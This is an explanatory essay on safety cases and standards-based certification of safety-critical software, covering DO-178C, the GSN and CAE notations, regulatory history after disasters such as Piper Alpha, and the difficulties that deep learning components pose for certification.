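# Safety cases for software-based systems, and why deep learning strains certification by standards

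## What is a safety case, and how does it differ from complying with a standard?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The company that builds or operates the system usually writes the case, and a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor examines it before the system goes into service. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists rail, nuclear power, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, defence and the car industry among the fields that have adopted safety cases. The other main way to justify trust in critical software is to comply with a standard. A committee of experts agrees on what a careful developer should do, the developer does it, and the records of that work become the grounds for approval.

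Hawkins recounts that safety cases began in heavy industry after disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and that engineers later applied them to software. The software standards developed around programs that people write line by line to meet a specification. Deep learning instead produces software from data, and many of the checks in the standards have no obvious counterpart for it. It is an open question whether safety cases work any better for deep learning.

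### Basic terms

A hazard is a state of a system that could lead to harm. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly give two examples in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*: a car's brakes release unintentionally, and an aircraft has no working stall warning. Either can happen without an accident, since the car may be standing on level ground and the pilot may never fly slowly enough to stall. Software contributes to hazards only through the equipment it controls or monitors.

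Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Since no design eliminates risk, safety engineers aim for a tolerable level. In Britain the usual test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the expense of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Assurance means justified confidence that a system has some property, and also the work of gaining that confidence. Rushby (2015) explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that this work is hard because engineers would in principle have to consider every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong. Both searches are potentially infinite, and engineers have finite resources. Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or an independent body, that a system has the properties the rules require. The US Federal Aviation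 Administration (FAA), for example, certifies the designs of airliners.

Engineers therefore spend most effort where failure would do most harm. They give a system an integrity level, a grade based on how much harm its failure could cause, which determines how strict the development and checking must be. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the reactor protection system as a whole needed the highest level. It has a computerised part and a separate hard-wired part, and because the two fail independently, the engineers could accept a lower level for the software. The primary flight computer of the Boeing 777 has no such backup. Hawkins and colleagues report that its developers used triple redundancy and supplemented their testing with mathematical proofs.

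### What a standard requires

DO-178C, the guidance for software on civil aircraft, is a typical consensus standard, a document in which a committee of industry, regulators and other experts sets out accepted practice. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, issued it in December 2011, after a joint committee with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, had worked on it for more than six years. The previous edition, DO-178B, dates from 1992. Holloway writes in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that compliance with it was the primary route to regulatory approval for about two decades.

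The document is not law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the regulations, though a developer who chooses to use it must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA, the European regulator, takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D* (2017) and adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

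DO-178C consists of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows the developer has met them. One objective is that the software's high-level requirements agree with the requirements for the system around it. The developer reviews one set against the other, and the review record is the evidence. Much of the remaining evidence concerns traceability and structural coverage. Traceability is the ability to follow each requirement to the part of the software that meets it, and to follow that part back to the requirement. Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code or logic the tests have exercised.

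The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, DO-178C's form of integrity level. A separate safety assessment sets the level by the severity of the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. Rushby gives 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rapita Systems, a vendor of software testing tools, and Ansys' *What is DO-178C* give the same figure and agree on the numbers for the lower levels.

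| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: multiple injuries or some deaths possible, crew or aircraft badly impaired | 69 |
| C | Major: discomfort or minor injuries, reduced safety margins | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, such as a change of flight plan | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

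The largest step among the graded levels is by far the one between D and C. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B, but the difference is greater than the counts alone show, because at higher levels someone other than the developer must do more of the checks.

Approval based on compliance relies on the argument that software is fit for use because it conforms to an appropriate standard. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, observe that people often make this argument without stating it. They add that aviation software has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether the standards themselves "work".

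### The principles that the standards share

Other industries have their own standards, including IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and ISO 26262 for cars. They differ in vocabulary, recommended techniques and how they grade criticality. In IEC 61508, the grade depends on how much risk reduction the software must provide, while in ISO 26262 it also depends on whether a driver could still control the vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues nevertheless find a common core, which they call the "4+1" principles, and illustrate each principle with real systems, mostly ones that failed.

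Principle 1 is that the safety requirements for software must address the ways in which the software could contribute to hazards. For example, infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to a patient at a set rate, have a known fault called key bounce, in which the software reads one keystroke as several, so a nurse might enter 10 millilitres an hour and the pump would register 100. The requirement has to specify this failure so that someone can check for it, because a general demand that the software be correct does little to prevent it.

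Principle 2 requires engineers to preserve the intent of broad requirements when they break them into detailed ones. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its high-level requirement was sound: the spoilers and thrust reversers must not deploy until the aircraft is on the ground. The detailed requirements defined "on the ground" as a weight of more than 12 tons on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side, and the wheel that touched skimmed over the water without spinning up, so neither condition was met. The software followed its specification and did not let the spoilers or thrust reversers deploy. Two of the 70 people on board died when the aircraft hit an embankment.

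Under Principle 3, the software must satisfy its requirements, and the developer must verify this by testing, review or mathematical proof. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its software shut down the descent engines too early. Investigators judged the testing inadequate, especially against brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

Principle 4 is that developers must find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements don't cover, whether it comes from the design or from mistakes. In August 2005, for example, a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth gave its crew false warnings, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it. After a restart, the software no longer treated that accelerometer as faulty, and started using it again when a backup accelerometer also failed.

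The "+1" is that confidence in the other four must match the software's contribution to risk. Integrity levels put this into practice.

The standards do not address all five equally well. Hawkins and colleagues judge that the standards cover the satisfaction of requirements thoroughly. All of them require traceability, but they put little emphasis on recording why a detailed requirement preserves the intent of the broader one, which was the weak point at Warsaw. Hazard analysis of the software design itself gets the least attention, because the standards assign safety analysis to system engineers and leave software developers to show correctness.

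### What a safety case adds

According to Rushby, standards essentially specify only the evidence that a developer must produce, whereas a safety case also contains an explicit argument for why that evidence is enough. This difference matters when a developer wants to depart from the usual methods. DO-178C allows alternatives if the developer can give a rationale for them, but it includes no explicit rationale for its own methods with which to compare the developer's.

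Some reasoning must still have guided the committee. As part of a NASA project for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C, level by level, in *Explicate '78*. They found it difficult to discern the warrants, the reasons that connect the evidence to the conclusions. They also found that the whole argument relies on a process outside the document to get the safety of the system right. On this reading, a standard contains an argument that a committee made once for a broad class of systems, while a safety case contains one that a developer makes for a particular system and lays open to inspection.

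Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, gives a definition that much later work repeats. A safety case should set out a clear and complete argument, one that can withstand criticism, for believing that a system is "acceptably safe" when people operate it in a given context. Kelly uses "acceptably" because absolute safety is unattainable, and refers to "context" because almost anything can be dangerous if misused, with a house-brick as the example. A "system" can be a network of pipes or a set of operating procedures as well as software. People also use "safety case" for the document that presents the argument, but Kelly warns that a company can have a document with that title that contains no compelling argument.

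An assurance case is like a safety case but can address any property, such as security or reliability. In *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, adopts a standard's definition of an assurance case as a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that supports the contention that its top-level claim holds. SCSC doesn't require a single format, but it expects the case to change with the system, from first concept to retirement, and to inform decisions along the way.

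Every safety case has claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises authors to write each claim as a single unambiguous sentence with a subject and a verb, so a claim would read "the brakes engage within half a second" rather than "braking". Evidence includes test results, analyses and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, often through several layers of smaller claims. Kelly reviewed a number of safety cases and found that authors often neglected the argument. Some cases included hundreds of pages of failure analysis without explaining how it related to safety.

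Authors also have to state assumptions, which the case relies on without arguing for them. In a typical example from Holloway and Graydon, an argument that the developers have eliminated all identified hazards may assume that they identified every credible hazard.

### Why the argument falls short of proof

In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If A implies B, and A holds, then B holds, whatever A and B stand for. Safety arguments are mostly inductive because their premises strongly support the conclusion but don't guarantee it. Ten thousand correct doses are good grounds for trusting a pump, but the next dose could still be wrong. Even a mathematical proof about a program applies to the physical machine only if the mathematical model matches the hardware and its surroundings.

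Much of the vocabulary of safety cases comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s analysed everyday arguments into data, claims, warrants that link the two, and rebuttals that name exceptions. Safety engineers now often use the word "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in a case. Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal gives a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as a record of a type of failure that was claimed to be impossible. An undercutting challenge gives a reason to doubt the support for the conclusion, such as evidence that a test rig gave unreliable readings, without showing that the conclusion is false.

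Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence on the field is unfortunate. Toulmin was concerned with disputes in areas such as ethics and aesthetics, where the parties may not even agree on the premises. His scheme does not separate an argument's form from its subject matter, and that separation is what makes logic useful. Rushby would stay closer to classical logic and adapt it. But he concedes that there is no satisfactory, generally agreed method for judging how strong an inductive argument is. Two competent assessors can therefore read the same safety case and disagree about whether it is good enough, with no calculation to settle it.

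### Two notations

A safety case can be written in ordinary prose, and Kelly shows that this works when the prose is good. But large cases accumulate cross-references until readers can't follow the argument, which is why many engineers draw it as a diagram.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its symbols. A rectangle holds a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, a short description of how the goals beneath it support the goal above. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to an item of evidence. Ovals hold assumptions and justifications, marked A or J. Another symbol gives context, such as a definition or the scope of the system. Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run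 to its context. A small hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that the author has not yet developed. The rules forbid loops, so no goal can support itself.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. It has an element for each part of its name, and Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* treats the argument element as optional where the intended readers would find the step obvious. According to Rushby, CAE and GSN differ on the surface mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows. The larger difference is that CAE puts more emphasis on the written justification for each step, which can be long, while GSN puts more on the overall structure, so that a reader may grasp the gist of a case from the diagram alone.

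Neither notation makes a weak argument strong. SCSC's notation standard states that using GSN does not establish that the diagram's claims are true. Rushby went further in 2015, criticizing parts of both notations for lacking a precise meaning, so that two readers could interpret an assumption or a context box differently.

### One infusion pump, justified twice

Suppose a company makes an insulin infusion pump, and the main worry is an overdose. This worry is realistic, since the US Food and Drug Administration received over 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps of all kinds between 2005 and 2009. About 1% of the reports concerned deaths and 34% serious injuries.

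Under a simplified standards-based approach, the company might hand its assessor a checklist with every item ticked:

- The team wrote the software requirements, and a second engineer reviewed them.
- Every requirement traces to code, and all code traces back to a requirement.
- The code follows the company's programming rules.
- The tests cover every requirement and exercise every line of code.
- An engineer from outside the team checked the test records.

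The items on this list are worth doing, and an assessor can verify them quickly, but none of them checks that the patient gets the right amount of insulin. Suppose the requirement is "deliver the rate received from the keypad", and key bounce turns an entry of 10 into 100. The pump passes because the software delivers the 100 it received, even though the patient needed 10. A developer working to a real standard should have caught the problem earlier, in the hazard analysis for the whole device, but the checklist doesn't show the assessor whether that analysis led to the right requirement.

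A safety case starts from the danger. The top layers below follow a worked example in Hawkins, and the branch about keys and limits is an invented extension of it. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, which is dangerously low blood sugar.

- Claim: the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
  - Strategy: consider in turn each hazard in the hazard log, the company's running list of known hazards.
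    - Claim: the design adequately controls the risk of hypoglycaemia.
      - Claim: one press of a key enters one digit. Evidence: test results from new and worn keypads, with short and long presses.
      - Claim: the pump refuses any rate above the patient's limit. Evidence: a review of the limit-checking code, and tests at, below and above the limit.
      - Claim: the pump stops and sounds an alarm if the measured flow exceeds the rate on the display. Evidence: tests in which engineers deliberately cause the motor to run too fast.
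    - Claim: the design adequately controls the risk of hyperglycaemia, or high blood sugar. (Not yet developed.)
    - Claim: the design adequately controls the risk of infection. (Not yet developed.)

Context notes define the terms in the top claim. "Infusion pump" means the device described in a particular design document, "routine use" means use according to the user's guide, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.

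An assessor can now question whether the three claims about keys, limits and flow are enough to control hypoglycaemia. A nurse might set the patient's limit wrongly, for example, and the second barrier would then fail without any fault in the software. Hawkins builds this kind of questioning into the method by having developers challenge each layer before they add the next. The manufactured pump may differ from the one in the design document, so the developer needs separate grounds for confidence that the two match. A user might modify the device, and the developer can answer that challenge with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. Experience with earlier pumps had revealed allergic reactions to their materials, a hazard missing from the log, so the developer has to update the log.

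A safety case can still use the evidence gathered for a standard's checklist. Review records and coverage figures can support the claim that the code is free of certain mistakes, or give grounds for trusting other evidence. Kelly notes that engineers usually regard arguments from the quality of the process as weaker than direct arguments about the product, though still useful beside them. A safety case requires judgement because, unlike a checklist, it does not set out in advance what will be enough. The developer has to argue that the evidence is sufficient, and the assessor has to decide whether to believe the argument.

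### Software that learns its behaviour

In both versions of the pump example, somebody wrote down what the software should do and somebody else wrote code to do it. A neural network, the kind of program used in deep learning, gets its behaviour from training instead. It consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, so that its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). That output becomes an input to the next layer. Engineers choose the number of layers and units, but they do not choose the weights. To build a pedestrian detector, for example, they collect training data, such as street photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian. A training algorithm repeatedly runs the photographs through the network, measures how far its answers are from the marks,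 and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The finished network may contain millions or billions of weights, and usually no single weight corresponds to an identifiable rule. The code that runs the network is short, mostly multiplication and addition, and would be the same if the network had learned to find traffic lights instead. A deep learning component is a system part whose behaviour comes from such a network. Its operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work, such as certain road types, speeds and weather. The training data are only a sample of that domain. If all the photographs came from dry summer days and the car then drives through snow, good results on the photographs are weak evidence of how the detector will behave. Engineers use the term distribution shift for such a difference between the data used to train and test a network and the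 data it receives in use.

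## Why did industry and academia turn to safety cases, and how far do they agree?

Safety cases are older than most safety-critical software. They grew out of dissatisfaction with the earlier practice of writing the remedy for the last accident into law. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in northern England and blocked the only mineshaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required every mine seam to have at least two outlets. Rushby describes how later laws relied more and more on codes that professional societies maintained. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed its first boiler code in 1914, and a century later the code ran to more than 16,000 pages. Such rules are easy to check, but they cover only dangers that someone has already encountered.

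### From reactors to oil platforms

The British nuclear industry began to write safety cases for its designs in the 1950s, after the Windscale fire, and legislation introduced in 1965 made them compulsory. Early cases were narratives that described the plant and gave the reasons for its design. According to the national regulator, ONR, the conditions of British nuclear site licences still require a licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review its cases periodically.

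In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens generalized the idea. It argued that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods, and that the decision to require a precaution should take its cost into account. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. That year an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive (HSE) drafted rules that would have required hazardous plants to produce something close to a safety case. Before the rules took effect, another accident released a large quantity of dioxin at Seveso in Italy. The European Community then issued a directive that drew on the British draft.

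Offshore oil and gas were still under older arrangements when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented its findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The first explosion occurred in a gas compression module, but Cullen found that the underlying causes were poor communication and weak management. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, and the operator, Occidental, had been successfully prosecuted for some of them. But the inspections paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety, and the company's senior managers were too easily satisfied that all was well.

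The main one of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that each operator should assess its own installation and present the result to the regulator as a safety case. The case had to cover the company's safety management, its control of major hazards, a temporary refuge for the crew, and the means of escape and rescue. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Cullen wanted most of the new regulations to set goals, though he expected some detailed rules to remain.

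*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* turned the recommendation into law and included a duty to conform with the safety case once it existed. The rules took effect on 31 May 1993. Under regulation 7, the operator of a fixed platform must send HSE a safety case at least six months before decommissioning starts, and may not go ahead until HSE has accepted it. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that operators submitted 215 cases for existing installations and designs, all on time except one from Norway that arrived a day late. Writing as an HSE official, Baily (1996) says in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that the new regime was completed in November 1995.

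Rushby reports that within a decade of the change, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry had fallen by more than 75%. It is hard to know how much safety cases contributed, because the other recommendations changed equipment, emergency planning and the regulator at about the same time, and no British platforms stayed under the old rules for comparison.

### How software entered the safety case

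In the late 1970s Britain was considering a switch from its own gas-cooled reactors to the American pressurised water design, which relied more on computers, including for the safety-critical shutdown of the reactor. The engineers who worked on the safety case realised they had no good way to fit computer systems into it. They could explain in a narrative why a pressure vessel has thick walls, but it was much less obvious how test reports and code reviews bore on whether a reactor would shut down. They responded with the "structured safety case", which had to include an argument explaining how the evidence met the goals.

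For some years authors still wrote the argument as continuous prose. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the reasoning, though they often found a convincing argument once they had done so. Researchers at the University of York and at Adelard responded with the notations GSN and CAE and with methods for building a case alongside the system. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore place the practical roots of safety cases in the nuclear industry of the 1950s and their conceptual basis in the 1990s.

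York and Adelard also influenced the rules. Around 2000 the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) drafted SW01, which set requirements for software in the ground systems that handle air traffic. York Software Ltd helped with the first version, and Adelard and another consultancy helped with later ones. In defence, Adelard put its ideas into the software part of a new version of Defence Standard 00-56, as Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (2004). Issue 4 of that standard (2007) became the contractual safety standard for UK Ministry of Defence projects. Its main requirement, as Menon, Hawkins and colleagues summarise it in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, is a structured argument, supported by diverse evidence, that a system is safe for a defined purpose in a defined environment. Habli and colleagues note that British rail systems also need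 a safety case for approval.

Safety cases spread less evenly outside Britain. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of infusion pumps to submit a safety case when they notify it of a new model before marketing. Rushby calls this a requirement, but the FDA set it out in guidance, which is formally only a recommendation. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, made a safety case one of the products of developing a car's electronic systems, and it also includes tables of methods for each integrity level.

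The broadest American endorsement came in 2007, when a committee of the National Academies published *Software for Dependable Systems*. The committee treated software as "guilty until proven innocent" and put the burden of proof on the developer. It recommended a "dependability case", which is an assurance case under another name. The developer states exactly which properties the system will have in the real world and under which assumptions, then gathers evidence that an outsider can assess. The committee wrote that certification regimes and consensus standards had a mixed record, with some largely ineffective and others counterproductive, and that all relied too heavily on testing.

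The same committee also complained of a pervasive lack of evidence about software failures, development methods and the benefits of certification, and said it had too little data to support or contradict any particular approach. Its recommendation was a response to this gap. If nobody knows which methods produce dependable software, a developer cannot justify a product by naming the method and has to produce evidence about the product itself. This is a good reason to ask for a case, but it does not show that systems with cases have fewer accidents.

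### The reasons for the change

*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) uses the example of a cliff to distinguish prescriptive from goal-based regulation. A prescriptive rule requires the landowner to put up a rail one metre high, while a goal-based rule requires the landowner to prevent people from falling and to explain why the chosen barrier is enough. The paper, written by people from the CAA and Adelard, sets out most of the reasons that supporters of safety cases still give.

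One reason for the change is that prescriptive rules can obscure who is responsible for safety. Once a company has put up the rail that a rule requires, it has met its legal duty. If someone then climbs over and falls, the fault appears to lie with the rule and its writers, although the law holds the company responsible for safety. A company that has to argue that its own barrier is safe cannot shift the blame so easily. Rushby also describes the change as meant to end a "check the box" mentality, so that companies would take the trouble to understand their own hazards.

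Safety cases also leave room for new techniques. Prescriptive rules are based on past experience, so they may be unsuitable for an innovative design or even create new dangers. Penny and colleagues argue that the innovator is better placed than the regulator to ensure that a new design is safe. DO-178C, unlike the previous edition, makes limited allowance for this view by mentioning an assurance case as one way for a developer to justify an alternative method.

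The slow pace of revision makes the problem worse. DO-178B stayed in force for nearly two decades, during which programmers took up object-oriented languages, began to generate code from graphical models, and learned to use mathematical proof on larger programs. DO-178C covers these developments mostly in separate supplements, with few substantive changes to the main text. A standard that lags too far behind can prevent a company from using the best current practice. Bishop and colleagues accept that relying on standards works well where the technology is stable and experience is extensive, but they recommend explicit arguments for fields that move fast.

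Another reason is that reviewers can challenge a rationale only if they can see it. The aviation industry learned this from DO-178A, the 1985 edition of its software standard. In an account Rushby quotes, Leslie Johnson describes how people misused it: they read its diagrams literally, rejected any development process but the traditional one, and generally failed to understand why its requirements existed. Rushby's reading of DO-178C shows that users still have to infer much of the rationale. One section lists seven objectives for reviewing the software's high-level requirements. Two clearly serve to establish that the requirements include everything the system needs and nothing extraneous. The purpose of the other five is less obvious. For example, one is that the requirements must be verifiable. Rushby suggests that this increases confidence in the comparison between the requirements and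 the system's needs, because reviewers can hardly check a vague requirement against anything. A developer who wants to replace one of these five objectives has to guess its purpose.

Penny and colleagues add a commercial reason. International agreements promote open markets, so a supplier of air traffic equipment may arrive with evidence gathered under any of several industries' standards. A regulator who insists on one standard shuts some suppliers out, and one who accepts them all needs a common measure. SW01 provides it by fixing what every supplier has to show:

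- All the evidence comes from a known version of the software, the one that the supplier will deliver.
- The safety requirements state what is necessary and sufficient for safety in the system as a whole.
- The software satisfies those requirements.
- Every safety requirement traces to the design and the finished software, and the software's other functions do no harm.

The supplier chooses the evidence, but its rigour has to match a level from 1 to 5, which the air traffic service provider sets and the regulator has to accept. At the higher levels, SW01 calls for a second, independent argument, because a single source of evidence may leave something out. Penny and colleagues also wanted the level to reflect a project's circumstances, so that an inexperienced contractor at the end of a long supply chain would face more scrutiny than an experienced one with a familiar design, but they left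 this out because they could not find an acceptable way to write it down. This illustrates a drawback of flexibility, because an experienced regulator may know which projects deserve suspicion, but companies cannot plan for that judgement if nobody can explain it.

### One braking system, two justifications

Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid compared the two approaches in *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013). They described how a developer could build an assurance case for the software of an aircraft wheel braking system, and how the developer could instead gain assurance by following prescriptive guidelines. They compared the results on clarity, rationale, amenability to review, predictability and effort, and concluded that the approaches complement each other. In their view, even a developer who has followed a prescriptive standard needs an argument to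 explain how the resulting evidence bears on safety.

The study is a worked example by researchers from the university where GSN originated. It can show what each kind of justification reveals, but not which one leads to safer brakes. Other sources on the same five criteria suggest that neither approach is better on all of them.

Assurance cases are almost by definition better than standards on clarity and rationale, because they contain the reasoning that standards leave out. However, this advantage depends on good writing, as Wilson, Kelly and McDermid found when they had to work to extract the arguments from industrial cases.

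A safety case gives the assessor an explicit argument to challenge, but a standard has usually had far more reviewers. Industry, regulators and outside experts spend years on a document like DO-178C, and then hundreds of projects test it in use. Perhaps only the regulator and the people who wrote it will ever examine the safety case for a single product. This limited review is Rushby's largest concern about safety cases, because people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and the best remedy is scrutiny by many reviewers with different points of view.

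Standards that set fixed objectives are more predictable for developers than goal-based ones. A developer of Level A software knows at the start that there are 71 objectives to meet, and can plan and budget for them. Under a goal-based standard, the developer may not learn until late in the project that the assessor finds the argument too weak. The history of Defence Standard 00-56 suggests that industry wanted more predictability. Issue 4 left the choice of evidence open, and Menon and colleagues describe a later Standard of Best Practice on how software developers could comply with it.

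Effort is the hardest of the five to judge. An argument costs money to write and review, though it may save money by showing that a customary test contributes nothing. Habli and colleagues report many anecdotal complaints that safety cases are not worth their substantial cost, but very little research that could confirm or refute those complaints.

### The record of DO-178C

The best argument for standards is the safety of airliners. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software. Some incidents did result from faulty requirements for systems implemented in software, but DO-178C takes those requirements as given, and other guidelines cover how engineers arrive at them. One such incident was the A320 overrunning the runway at Warsaw, where the software met its requirements.

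The worst accidents since Rushby wrote also involved faulty requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as its designers had specified. The National Academies committee thought that bugs in code cause only a tiny proportion of software failures, and that mistakes in finding, recording and analysing requirements are by far the largest class. DO-178C therefore appears to work very well against bugs in code, which now cause few accidents, partly thanks to such standards, but requirements are a large exception.

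It is less clear why it works. The US regulations say that a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", but do not define the term. FAA guidance explains it as so unlikely that nobody expects such a failure in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type, and gives a figure of about one in a billion per flight hour as an aid to judgement. No set of reviews and tests can justify that much confidence in a program directly. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, offers a statistical explanation based on research at Adelard and City University in London. Let p be the probability that the software contains no critical fault at all, and let q be the probability that software with such a fault fails on any given flight. The probability that it gets through n flights without failing is then

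p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the number of flights, n, grows, but the first stays constant. If the work done under the standard justifies 90% confidence that the software is free of critical faults, the chance of seeing no failures never falls below 90%, however many flights there are. For example, if a faulty program would fail on one flight in a million, the chance of a million flights without a failure is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 94%.

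A 90% chance that an aircraft type has no critical fault would still not be good enough for an industry with many types, since about one type in ten would have such a fault. The model therefore relies on experience in service. A new type starts with a small fleet, so at first the regulator needs confidence only that a few aircraft will fly without failure for the next few months. Each period without a failure then supports a prediction for a larger fleet over the next period. Airlines also report incidents promptly, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 787 in January 2013 over battery problems.

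On this account, DO-178C only has to make serious faults uncommon, not achieve a one-in-a-billion failure rate, because the fleet grows gradually and the industry investigates every incident. The model explains the record after the fact, and nobody has measured the 90% it assumes. But if the model is roughly right, another industry could not expect the same results from copying DO-178C alone. A company that sent the same software to a million cars overnight would lose the protection of a small initial fleet.

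The National Academies committee suggested instead that the excellent record of avionics software came largely from a culture of meticulous attention to detail and aversion to risk, and that much of the benefit of DO-178B might come from the way its strict requirements foster that culture. Rushby also calls present practices "undeniably effective" but admits that "we do not really know why".

Older industries also did well under prescriptive rules. In the decade from 1866, according to figures Rushby cites, 561 boilers exploded and killed 636 people. In the decade from 1886, there were 317 explosions and 185 deaths, even though manufacturers had begun to run their boilers at much higher pressures. An 1899 assessment of the British boiler laws credited better design and operation, and improvements such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them. Deaths fell by about 70%, close to the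 fall in reportable accidents that followed the introduction of offshore safety cases, so before-and-after figures of this kind support both approaches equally.

### How wide the agreement is

Academic papers often describe safety cases as established practice. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) calls them a widely used technique of the previous two decades, citing a 2010 paper by Bloomfield and Bishop, who both worked at Adelard, a company that sells advice on safety cases. Such citations are common in this literature. York and Adelard developed the notations and helped to write the British standards, and their members wrote many of the papers that report the method's success. Even Rushby, who worked in California and criticises both notations, thanks Bloomfield, Kelly and McDermid for information about the history and current practice.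 These connections don't make the claims wrong, but they show that many endorsements can come from a fairly small group of people.

NASA's support is also qualified. It paid for Rushby's original study, which he wrote with colleagues from Boeing, and for Holloway's reconstruction of the argument in DO-178C, which does not propose to replace that standard. Rushby describes the NASA version of his study as even-handed and the later one as his personal opinion. He considers safety cases an attractive and potentially effective next step, but warns that their appeal may be specious because people may be unable to assess very large arguments reliably.

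The car industry offers a similar mixture. *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262* describes assurance cases as gaining momentum. The paper is by Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues from McMaster University in Canada and a Toyota laboratory in California. Adler and Klaes, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, propose using assurance cases for machine learning in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). They discussed the proposal at a workshop with people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. The workshop was a consultation about autonomous machinery and did not commit German car makers to anything.

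Adler and Klaes give a reason for using safety cases that applies to any industry with graded standards. IEC 61508 and similar standards contain tables of the measures that a developer must apply to software at each integrity level. A committee writing such a table for machine learning would not know how effective its measures had to be, because the standards never state how effective the existing measures are for ordinary code. The committee could not use the standards' failure rates for hardware either, because a safety function at the highest level may fail only between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, and Adler and Klaes put the error rate of typical trained classifiers between one in ten and one in a thousand. They conclude that developers should instead argue, for each system, that the measures they chose are sufficient.

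Civil aviation is the largest exception to the trend towards safety cases, since airborne software is still approved mainly through DO-178C. Even within aviation, though, the CAA in Britain wanted explicit arguments for the ground computers that guide aircraft, while the software on board followed the standard. Bishop and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that a strong body of opinion still favoured prescription. Alan Wassyng and others would prefer highly prescriptive standards written for each domain, an approach that Habli and colleagues cite and regard as a credible rival to safety cases.

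In practice the two camps have moved closer together. Wassyng also co-wrote the template that derives an assurance case from ISO 26262. Rushby recommends that future editions of DO-178C take the form of an assurance case template, which many experts would scrutinise and each developer would adapt. SW01 already worked somewhat like this, since it fixed the upper claims and left the lower ones to the supplier. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticises developers who think compliance is sufficient, and equally those who build a safety case but ignore the body of knowledge in the standards. He calls it sensible to combine safety cases with standards, and adds that there is no consensus on the software standards themselves. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, point to one disputed assumption, that software developed to a higher integrity level will have fewer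 critical failures.

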